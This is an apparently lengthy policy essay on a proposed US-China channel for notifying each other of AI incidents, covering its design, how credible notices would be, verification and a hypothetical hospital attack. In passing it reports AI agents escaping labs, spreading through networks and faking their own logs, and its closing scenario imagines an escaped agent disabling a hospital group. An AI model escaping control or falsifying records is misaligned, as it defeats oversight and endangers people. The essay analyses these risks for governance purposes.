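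A list of contacts soon goes out of date, so Karson and Koh want routine exchanges as well. One office could send a made-up incident report at an unannounced hour and see how long the other takes to acknowledge it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The two sides could exchange test messages without a concession on chips and without revealing much about their AI.

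Choosing the offices is harder. Asia Society's June 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test advanced models and the officials who can give orders are mostly different people.

On the American side, the main source of expertise is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CAISI could judge whether a Chinese notice made technical sense and would know whom to ask at an American laboratory. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't order a company to search its records. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly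 told it to pause publishing evaluations.

China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that appeared in February 2025. It isn't a government agency, and it doesn't test models itself, although several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA could provide a list of experts to call after an incident, but it has no duty officer to take a message at night. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make its participation awkward.

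Karson and Koh would therefore have diplomats run the channel with support from specialists. The State Department would work with CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. State already runs the American end of the nuclear notification link, so it has staff who know this kind of work. But neither State nor the Chinese foreign ministry leads the current AI dialogue, and Asia Society expects coordination with so many other agencies to stretch Bessent's small staff.

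Chinese officials might also be cautious because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so any technical description they sent could reach the officials who enforce the export controls.

### Voluntary notices and a duty to notify

Karson and Koh's design centres on voluntary notices. Each government would send technical facts when it chose to, using a common form based on existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Chinese experts also like the idea of exchanging incident reports, but they care who designs the form. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal reporting, yet says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions first among the tasks of their proposed dialogue.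 That order makes sense, because China might not use a form that CAISI wrote without Chinese input.

A duty to notify would go further, because it would require messages that the sender had strong reasons not to send. None of the American proposals includes a legally binding duty. Paul Triolo's agreed threshold, backed by domestic reporting rules, comes closest. He has also suggested that the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this is too much to hope for in the next phase. They call for neither a treaty nor shared norms, although they would accept a commitment by the two governments to contact each other about urgent events between meetings. The firmest public call for obligations came from the Chinese state broadcaster's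 commentary account.

The chip controls would not stop the two governments from agreeing on such a duty, since neither would have to hand over any technology. The difficulty is getting them to settle the details. Trump said in Shenzhen that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported.

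### Working on an incident together

Godek and Elmgren propose that the two sides consult after an incident and review what happened, with technical officials and industry representatives in the working groups. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare experiences with malfunctions. Each government would learn from a good review why an agent escaped and whether its own companies' agents could do the same.

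Some technical help has already crossed the border without a government arranging it. Xiao points out that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. The model was open-source, so the defenders could use it without asking Beijing. A joint review would be much harder, because investigators need records that only the responsible company has.

Chip controls become an obstacle here because an agent's logs may show which data centre it ran in, and so expose smuggled or illegally rented chips. The United States could promise not to use incident records in export cases, but the Commerce Department and many in Congress would probably object that a smuggler could gain protection by reporting an accident. Leaving hardware details out of the logs would be easier to agree on. What the agent did usually matters more to investigators than which chips it ran on. An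 independent expert would still have to check that nobody had removed anything else.

### Comparing ways to test models

The proposal with the most American support is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent mentioned in his November speech. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Officials could discuss how to organise a red team without handing over its results. Singer would bar them from explaining the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data, or sharing specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models.

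MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each side would describe its tests and then decide for itself what to adopt, without waiting for a matching promise. This suits a relationship with chip controls because neither side owes the other anything in return, which leaves less to bargain over. But either government could also hear about the other's tests and change nothing.

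The two countries test for somewhat different dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Chinese evaluations paid less attention than American ones to capabilities that matter for national security and more to politically sensitive content. The gap may be closing. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to Anthropic's.

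American secrecy is a growing difficulty. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified benchmark for deciding which models are dangerous enough in cyber operations to need closer government attention. CAISI could explain to Chinese experts how to run a fair test, but could not tell them the threshold Washington uses. Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than cyberattacks, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties, while each suspects the other of hacking. Xiao would include cyberattacks from the start, but advice on testing a model's hacking skills also helps the recipient build better hacking tools.

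The exchange also can't easily extend to the models themselves. Asia Society warns that when Chinese researchers argue they can't assess a system properly without access to it, people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to share American technology. The US government has begun to apply export controls to models as well as chips. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and by mid-July it had lifted the limits on only the less capable one, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

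### Inspection and verification

The most demanding plan would have the two governments check each other's AI industries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with limited public disclosures and research on verification, then adds secure communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Later stages include a ban on training above a strict threshold. To enforce the ban, the parties would gather chips in known locations, monitor chip production and verify how the chips were being used.

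Of these arrangements, only this one could show whether a company was secretly training a dangerous model, but it would require each side to reveal where its computing power is. China would have to tell the US government about chips that Chinese companies may have obtained in violation of US export controls. American companies would have to let foreigners learn about data centres that they keep secret even from domestic competitors.

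Washington already knows from export licences where many chips are, which could help verification, but export controls also give Beijing a strong reason to hide the rest. A government is unlikely to give a full inventory of its chips to a rival that is trying to reduce their number. Inspection would therefore need a different chip policy first, probably one in which China gained legal access to some chips in return for declaring all of them.

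The plan may even make the lighter steps harder for Beijing to accept, since it treats a communication channel as a stage toward limits on training. Karson and Koh want to leave room to widen their channel's scope later, which a Chinese official who already suspects a trap could take as confirmation. It would help if both governments said publicly that joining the channel commits neither of them to stricter measures.

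### What a notice is worth as evidence

Research on which confidence-building measures would suit AI is still thin. A 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab produced a list of six, including crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint red-teaming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed how earlier confidence-building measures might apply to advanced AI as an open research question. Most of the proposals above also do not explain why a government should believe a notice it receives. A calculation with invented figures helps show when it should.

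Suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in a ministry's systems and thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose Washington reports 80% of accidents and falsely reports 20% of its attacks as accidents. For every 100 such intrusions, Washington would send 40 honest notices and 10 false ones, so a notice raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. The other 50 intrusions would bring no notice, and only 10 of them would be accidents, so silence lowers the probability to 20%.

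The value of the notice depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates, which is 80 to 20, or 4. A notice multiplies the odds of an accident by that number:

odds of accident after a notice = odds before × (share of accidents reported ÷ share of attacks reported as accidents)

If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a notice does not change Beijing's estimate. Prior suspicion matters too. If Beijing initially put the chance of an accident at 10%, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan, the same notice would raise it to just 31%, and Beijing would still think an attack more likely.

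| Invented case | Accidents reported | Attacks reported as accidents | Chance of accident after a notice | Chance of accident without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest sender | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Attackers send notices as often as the careless | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Company slow to find its own agent | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Notice counts only with evidence that is costly to fake | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
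| Same, but secrecy deters most honest senders | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

The mostly honest case is unlikely to last if notices are easy to send. Once Beijing started believing them, American intelligence officers would have a reason to send more false ones, and the false share would rise above 20%. The sender's reputation offers some protection, because a government that Beijing caught lying could no longer use the channel for its real accidents. But an agency planning one very valuable operation might accept that loss.

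A useful notice therefore has to come with something that an attacker would be reluctant to provide. The simplest example is stopping the agent, which the ministry could see for itself. A spy who stopped would lose his access, while a company whose agent had escaped would want to stop it anyway. Stopping is weaker evidence that the notice is honest if the agent has already copied everything a spy could want.

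A list of what the agent took and left behind would be better. It could name the stolen passwords and the backdoors in the ministry's network, so that the ministry could disable both. An honest sender could provide this list without describing the model in much detail, while a spy would give up future access by providing it. The ministry could check each item, but even an honest list might be wrong, since agents can fake their logs, as OpenAI's agents did with some of theirs in July. The ministry could then mistake a missing item for a deliberate omission.

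Full logs would be the most persuasive evidence, since a false record of thousands of actions would have to match what the victim saw. They are also the evidence each side least wants to share, because American logs could reveal what an unreleased model can do and Chinese logs could reveal which chips a laboratory used. In the last row of the table, such worries keep most honest senders from providing evidence. Faking it is no easier than before, but Beijing can now infer almost nothing from a missing log, because innocent governments withhold logs nearly as often as guilty ones.

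The Treaty on Open Skies, a 1992 agreement that allowed unarmed observation flights over other members' territory, dealt with a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply its own aircraft. Similarly, Chinese experts could read selected American logs on a computer that the Americans provided, in a room where they couldn't copy anything. They would still have to trust that the logs on the screen were genuine. The Americans could make later changes detectable by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint on the first day, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone altered them.

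In the third row, the company takes so long to find its agent that Washington can report only half as many accidents in time. Silence then lowers the chance of an accident only to 43%, so Beijing would be wrong to treat it as a confession. But Beijing would have to know that American companies are slow, and an officer dealing with a live intrusion might not allow for the delay. A quick reply that Washington was asking the laboratories would be more useful than silence, even though it contains no evidence about the cause.

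The model omits criminals, who might be behind an intrusion that neither government knows about. It also omits what Beijing would learn from its own networks and spies. A notice would be one piece of evidence among several, and often not the best.

### Objections

#### Notices could help the other side's hackers

A notice might reveal an unpatched software flaw or what a secret model can do. VOA reports that Triolo thinks a channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect such information. A short first message would avoid most of the danger, and the company could report the flaw directly to the software's maker. The victim would already have records of what the agent did in its network, so a notice might reveal less about the model's abilities than American officials fear.

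The objection is stronger against Xiao's suggestion that the two sides also notify each other of flaws in AI systems. She describes how a Chinese state database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. An American company that privately disclosed a flaw could lose customers in China, or give Chinese intelligence a way in before it finished the repair. Both governments could leave such notices out at first and still keep most of the channel's value.

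#### Beijing could use the channel to ask for chips

American officials worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has in earlier mechanisms. Karson and Koh reply that a government won't use a channel as leverage if it thinks it needs the channel as much as the other side does. They see signs that China is coming to think so, since its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that Beijing takes the subject seriously at home, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing feels an urgent need for notices from Washington.

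Others would keep chip controls and AI safety separate. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. McGuire favours tighter export controls but doesn't think they rule out cooperation on safety, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the September proposal also kept the two separate.

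The United States would also have to show restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington not to use safety talks to weaken Chinese models or to press China to give up open-source releases. McGuire, however, wants talks to lead eventually to some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, which is close to what Beijing fears.

A channel can't be completely separated from chip controls, because the controls affect the mood in which officials meet. Xiao asks Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, not to lift the existing controls. Washington did the opposite in November. Her request is a smaller concession than lifting the controls, but American officials could still object that it would let Beijing delay a rule by scheduling a meeting. Publishing the dates of new rules and AI sessions well in advance might reduce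 the problem without giving either side a veto.

#### A channel could give false comfort

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that US-China crisis lines have generally failed to work as Washington expected when tensions were high. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the two militaries didn't speak for about 24 hours. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy's leadership at the time, told Fortune (2023). An official who counted on an AI channel might put off other precautions, or wait for an answer while an AI agent kept spreading.

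Regular tests would help by revealing a broken link or an unstaffed desk, but they can't show whether Beijing would choose to reply during a confrontation. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are more exposed to political disputes, but in August 2022 China also suspended talks with Washington on climate change and drugs. Officials should treat the channel as one source of information and keep other ways of judging an intrusion.

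#### The burden would fall unequally

American companies have disclosed more AI incidents than Chinese companies have, so under equal rules Washington might send ten notices for every one it received. Karson and Koh say that a voluntary channel would not favor either side, but if one country found and admitted many more of its accidents than the other, it would share more information than it received.

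This matters less than it seems, for two reasons. First, many American incidents would become public anyway, so Washington would often give up only a few days of secrecy by sending a private notice. Second, in the calculation above, a government's notices deserve belief when it reports most of its accidents. If China almost never reported anything, Washington would learn little from its silence, and China would find it harder to persuade Washington that a real accident was innocent.

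Still, Congress might not find that argument very convincing if it saw many American notices and no Chinese ones. A promise to answer questions as well would help, because if Beijing refused to answer an American official's question about a suspicious AI agent, the refusal would at least be on record.

### What no channel would do

No incident channel would slow AI development, because OpenAI could report every escape to Beijing within the hour and still train its next model on schedule. The September texts contain no request for companies to pause, and Bessent said in November that the two countries would keep competing, according to The Straits Times.

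A channel also wouldn't verify training runs. A company that trains a dangerous model without an accident has no incident to report, and its government may know very little about the model. By comparing test methods, Chinese officials would learn how American laboratories look for dangers, but not whether a particular laboratory had run the tests or what it was building.

The chip dispute would continue too. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That timetable depends on how fast Nvidia replaces its products, so better incident notices from Beijing would not shorten it. Analysts also told CNA that Beijing was prepared to answer further American restrictions in kind.

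A channel also would not stop a government that had decided to attack. That government could still deny the operation, or send a false notice calling it an accident. A channel could at most make the false claim harder to believe. If governments normally stopped a runaway agent and told the victim what it had taken, Beijing would have more reason to suspect an attack when Washington claimed an intrusion was accidental but did neither.

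## How the rivalry is managed without a binding channel

The incident channel has been promised but does not yet exist. For now, Beijing usually learns of American suspicions about AI when a company or government agency publishes an accusation, which the Chinese foreign ministry then denies.

### Incidents become public accusations

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful. The agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. On 13 November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored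 group was responsible.

Trump and Xi met in Busan during the roughly seven weeks between the investigation and the announcement. There is no public sign that anyone in Washington asked Beijing about the case.

A day after Anthropic's announcement, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, told reporters that he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and said that China opposes hacking (ministry transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*). He had little to check, because Anthropic had neither explained how it identified the hackers nor named any target, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. In its letter, the committee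 treated the case as proof of what hackers linked to China could now do with commercial American AI.

If Anthropic was right about the culprit, a private question would probably have produced the same denial. A private question would have been more useful if the hackers were criminals or contractors acting on their own, because Chinese officials could have investigated before taking a public position. Karson and Koh's design would have required Washington to ask before it was sure that a state was responsible.

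The two governments have quarrelled for longer over distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distillation on an industrial scale, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo appeared a few weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. The day after the memo appeared, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the claims a smear and told Washington to stop its "technological suppression of China", according to Anews' *China links US ‘smear’ of AI theft to ‘technological coercion’* (2026).

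On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further and accused six companies by name: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes Bessent as saying the same day that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", and China's commerce ministry as replying that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". On 20 September Bessent opened the first AI dialogue with He Lifeng.

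An incident channel is meant for sudden events, so it would do little about distillation, which is a continuing commercial practice. But the dispute over distillation could still damage the channel, because Washington is accusing the same companies whose accidents it would most want to hear about.

The latest accusation appeared on 4 December, when the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A Chinese engineer had released Artex in the summer to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* adds that it is not yet clear how significant the breaches were.

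China's embassy replied that the country "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities in accordance with the law". Lin had used almost the same words about Anthropic's case a year earlier. The embassy also called for more dialogue and new international rules. A private question might have produced more, since Chinese officials could presumably ask the engineer who had been using his tool.

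Anthropic said it published its accusation to help others strengthen their defences, which a secret notice to Beijing would not have done. None of these disputes has stopped a summit, but they are probably doing slower damage to trust. Chinese officials have dismissed so many American claims about AI that they may not believe an honest notice, and American officials have heard the standard denial so often that they learn nothing from it.

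### Reassurance depends on two presidents

The relationship between Trump and Xi has limited the damage so far. In July 2026 Trump claimed that China had carried out the largest compromise of election data in history. Beijing rejected the claim on 17 July, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took its mild response as a sign that Beijing wanted to protect the thaw. After the September advisory on distillation, China's foreign ministry asked Washington to carry out the two presidents' "important common understandings", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*.

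Officials in both countries are open about this dependence. In October 2025, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents' engagement had become the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship, according to AsiaOne's *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset*. In early December, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, called leader-to-leader relationships "tremendously important", The Korea Times reported. Bessent said the AI dialogue began "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

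Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has about two years left in office.

Summits give officials a deadline for producing something on AI, but incidents can happen between them. The attack on Hugging Face fell between the May and September summits and became public on 16 July, a day before Beijing answered Trump's election claims. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems instead, its investigators would have been looking for a culprit during that dispute.

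A scandal can intrude just as easily, as the Jensen Huang affair did days before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times reported that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the summit, although their departments had helped draft the new chip restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the paper that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that Chinese officials now needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team.

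Trump cannot promise Xi much about what Congress will do. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and lawmakers are already close to a deal to ban Chinese cars. The truce also expires that month, partly by American choice. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute said Washington preferred a brief extension to keep Beijing "on a short leash", according to Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*.

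An office with its own staff and written instructions would depend less on the two men, although in 2022 Beijing suspended military contacts that had both staff and written instructions. A binding agreement would at least carry over to the next American president, who could leave it only by withdrawing openly.

### Planning for the worst

Each government also has to guess what the other is building. China says it is focusing on using AI in factories and services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that some Americans wonder whether this is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper found that most insiders don't think so, and Sheehan pointed out that Chinese companies have much less money. In May OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

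The suspicion that China may be secretly trying to reach AGI still affects policy, because if the first country to get there wins everything, American companies should go faster. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported. Some American officials also worry that China could make up for its shortage of chips by copying or stealing models, which is a reason to restrict access to models as well as chips.

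Beijing responds to such measures by promoting self-reliance. The less Chinese companies buy from Americans and share with them, the less Washington knows about what those companies are doing.

American officials also judge the two countries' companies differently. Bessent said the attack on Hugging Face was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. He did not suggest Washington was to blame. When Chinese companies copied American models, however, American agencies said Beijing probably knew. They may be right, since China's government has more control over its companies than Washington has over American ones. But an official who assumes Beijing knows what its companies do will find it hard to believe a notice that an agent has escaped from one of them.

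I can't find good evidence that a channel would change this kind of planning. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for more than twenty years after the Moscow hotline opened. Arab News quoted Daniel Kritenbrink, a former US official, as saying the September summit had done "nothing to curb the competitive instincts of both sides on AI". A government with a secret laboratory in the mountains would send no notices about it unless something went wrong there, and it might not send one even then.

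Direct contact has sometimes corrected a specific fear, as General Milley's call to his Chinese counterpart did in 2020. An AI channel might do the same for fears about a single intrusion.

### What other contacts can do

Experts and former officials have discussed AI incidents for longer than the two governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, began in 2023. At its Venice meeting in September 2024, two years before Washington and Beijing promised a channel, the group called for national AI safety authorities to commit to incident reporting, among other measures.

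Such Track II talks are good at working out definitions and passing on worries, as they did before Milley's call. But the participants can't order a laboratory to search its records or promise that a government will hold back while it waits. They also meet too rarely to help during an emergency.

Companies can act faster than diplomats. In 2025, Anthropic warned victims directly, although the targets were in several countries. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face, less than two months before American agencies accused Z.ai of copying American models.

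That accusation shows why such help may be hard for the leading laboratories to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying. Anthropic also tightened its terms in 2025 to keep out users in countries where it does not sell, including China. An engineer who needed to warn a Chinese competitor would probably have to ask the company's lawyers first. The engineer also couldn't say whether the US government was involved, which is what Beijing would most want to know.

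The United Nations is slower but includes almost every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence about AI's dangers, and the dialogue lets countries that might suffer from an incident speak even if they didn't build the system. Neither can handle an urgent message, and the Trump administration opposes giving international bodies authority over AI.

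China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization could spread common reporting rules among its members. But the United States is not a member, so the organisation can't carry a notice between the two governments.

According to Sputnik's Chinese service, a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun in late September whether China was changing its position, since the new channel looked more like Washington's limited approach than China's broader one. Guo put the UN first, as Beijing always has, but also called talks with the United States an important path. Beijing may want both because the UN gives it more supporters and Washington has the information about American laboratories.

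### The case that no binding channel is needed

The existing arrangements may be good enough, because American and Chinese officials already talk often. Each country has an embassy in the other, their militaries held two sets of talks in November, and Bessent and He know each other well. Trump and Xi are about to meet for the fourth time this year. A president who wants to explain an accident can call the other, and any official below him might need his permission to do so anyway.

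There is also some reason for calm, since no known AI crisis between the two countries has escalated because they lacked a direct line. Neither Anthropic's accusation nor the September advisory is known to have led to retaliation. When an American command nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake, its own analyst stopped the operation without any need to contact Beijing. Asked about the Artex breaches, Trump said, "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us." If both governments expect to be hacked, they may be harder to provoke than advocates of a channel assume.

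A binding agreement could even make things worse. Government lawyers would try to narrow any duty their own side might break, and critics in Congress would look for Chinese violations. A government that missed a deadline because a company was slow to find its AI agent would look guilty. A voluntary channel is more likely to be set up, and officials could improve it after exchanging a few real messages. Peter Richardson of Counterpoint Research, a technology research firm, told Arab News that it would be "the first practical guardrail" even if it were as simple as a hotline.

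Much of this is persuasive, but the argument about existing contacts works best for incidents that are obviously serious. Officials will call each other if a city loses power, but they are less likely to call during the first day of a puzzling intrusion, before anyone knows whether it is serious enough to take to a minister.

The lack of a crisis so far is weak evidence that the rivalry can be managed without a binding channel. Anthropic's case and the Artex breaches were, as far as anyone knows, deliberate operations, which a channel would not have prevented. No public account describes an escaped American agent in a Chinese government network, or an escaped Chinese agent in an American one. Even a few such accidents without a crisis would prove little. If each had a one-in-four chance of causing a dangerous misreading, three accidents would still pass without one 42% of the time (0.75 ×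 0.75 × 0.75).

A binding text is harder to defend, because governments have broken or avoided binding duties to report bad news, and Washington and Beijing show little interest in signing one. A voluntary channel with trained staff would be more useful than a treaty draft. For accidents that a government would prefer to hide, the two sides could add a political commitment to answer each other's questions within, say, 12 hours. Neither government would have to disclose an accident before being asked, and the commitment would not need legislative approval.

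### A hospital attack, hour by hour

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027, an AI agent disables the computer network of a hospital group in Ohio. The agent had escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and was searching for spare computing power. Nobody ordered the attack. In Beijing it is 7 a.m. on Saturday. The scenario is deliberately set just before the trade truce expires on Sunday, and it assumes that officials have only the means of contact that exist today.

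During the first six hours, doctors lose access to patient records and ambulances go to other hospitals. The IT staff assume criminals want a ransom. They call the FBI, as federal agencies told hospitals to do in an August warning about a China-linked hacking group. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) lists what to report, including the time, place, type of activity and number of people affected. None of these details would show whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or a runaway AI agent.

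By noon on Saturday, 18 hours into the incident, analysts have seen that the intruder worked at machine speed and that some of the traffic came from servers rented by a Chinese company. Artex also works quickly, so the speed doesn't rule out Chinese intelligence. Richardson warned in September that it is often very hard to tell soon after an AI incident whether a state, a rogue actor or an accident caused it. The August warning makes a state attack the easiest explanation to believe. CISA should be helping, but it has lost many staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed head for nearly two years, The Straits Times reported.

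At 2 p.m. the American embassy calls the foreign ministry in Beijing, where it is 3 a.m. on Sunday. A duty officer promises to pass the message on. The Pentagon asks for a call on the defence link. If the usual 48 hours' notice applies, the call would take place on Monday afternoon. China's defence ministry doesn't supervise the laboratory and may know nothing about it. CISA could send the suspicious addresses to China's national computer emergency centre. That would probably be the most useful message of the weekend, but American lawyers and investigators want to check it first.

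Bessent could call He Lifeng, with whom he is trying to save the truce. But Bessent might hesitate to raise an attack he can't explain, or He Lifeng might think Bessent was inventing a threat to gain leverage. Trump could call Xi and would very likely get a quick answer, but Xi would have to ask his own officials, who can't yet explain the attack either.

The laboratory hasn't noticed, and even if it had, Chinese rules would not clearly require it to report damage in Ohio. If the laboratory belonged to one of the six companies accused in September, its managers might also expect American sanctions for admitting anything.

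On Sunday evening a newspaper reports that officials suspect China. A few hours later, on Monday afternoon in Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman says he is not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. This time he is telling the truth, but he would have said the same if the state had ordered the attack, so Washington learns nothing from his answer.

By Monday morning in Washington, members of Congress want sanctions. The truce has either lapsed or been extended at the last minute, and officials who opposed it have a new argument against it. Trump might dismiss the attack as he did the Artex breaches, though that would be harder if a patient had died in an ambulance on the way to a more distant hospital. Retaliation still seems unlikely after three days, since the evidence is poor and the hospitals are recovering. But military planners may already be preparing options, and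 Chinese officials may notice.

At 6 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours after the attack, most of the hospitals' computers are working again. The two governments have exchanged several messages, but neither has explained what happened. If the laboratory takes as long to identify its agent as OpenAI did in July, it will do so on Sunday 17 January.
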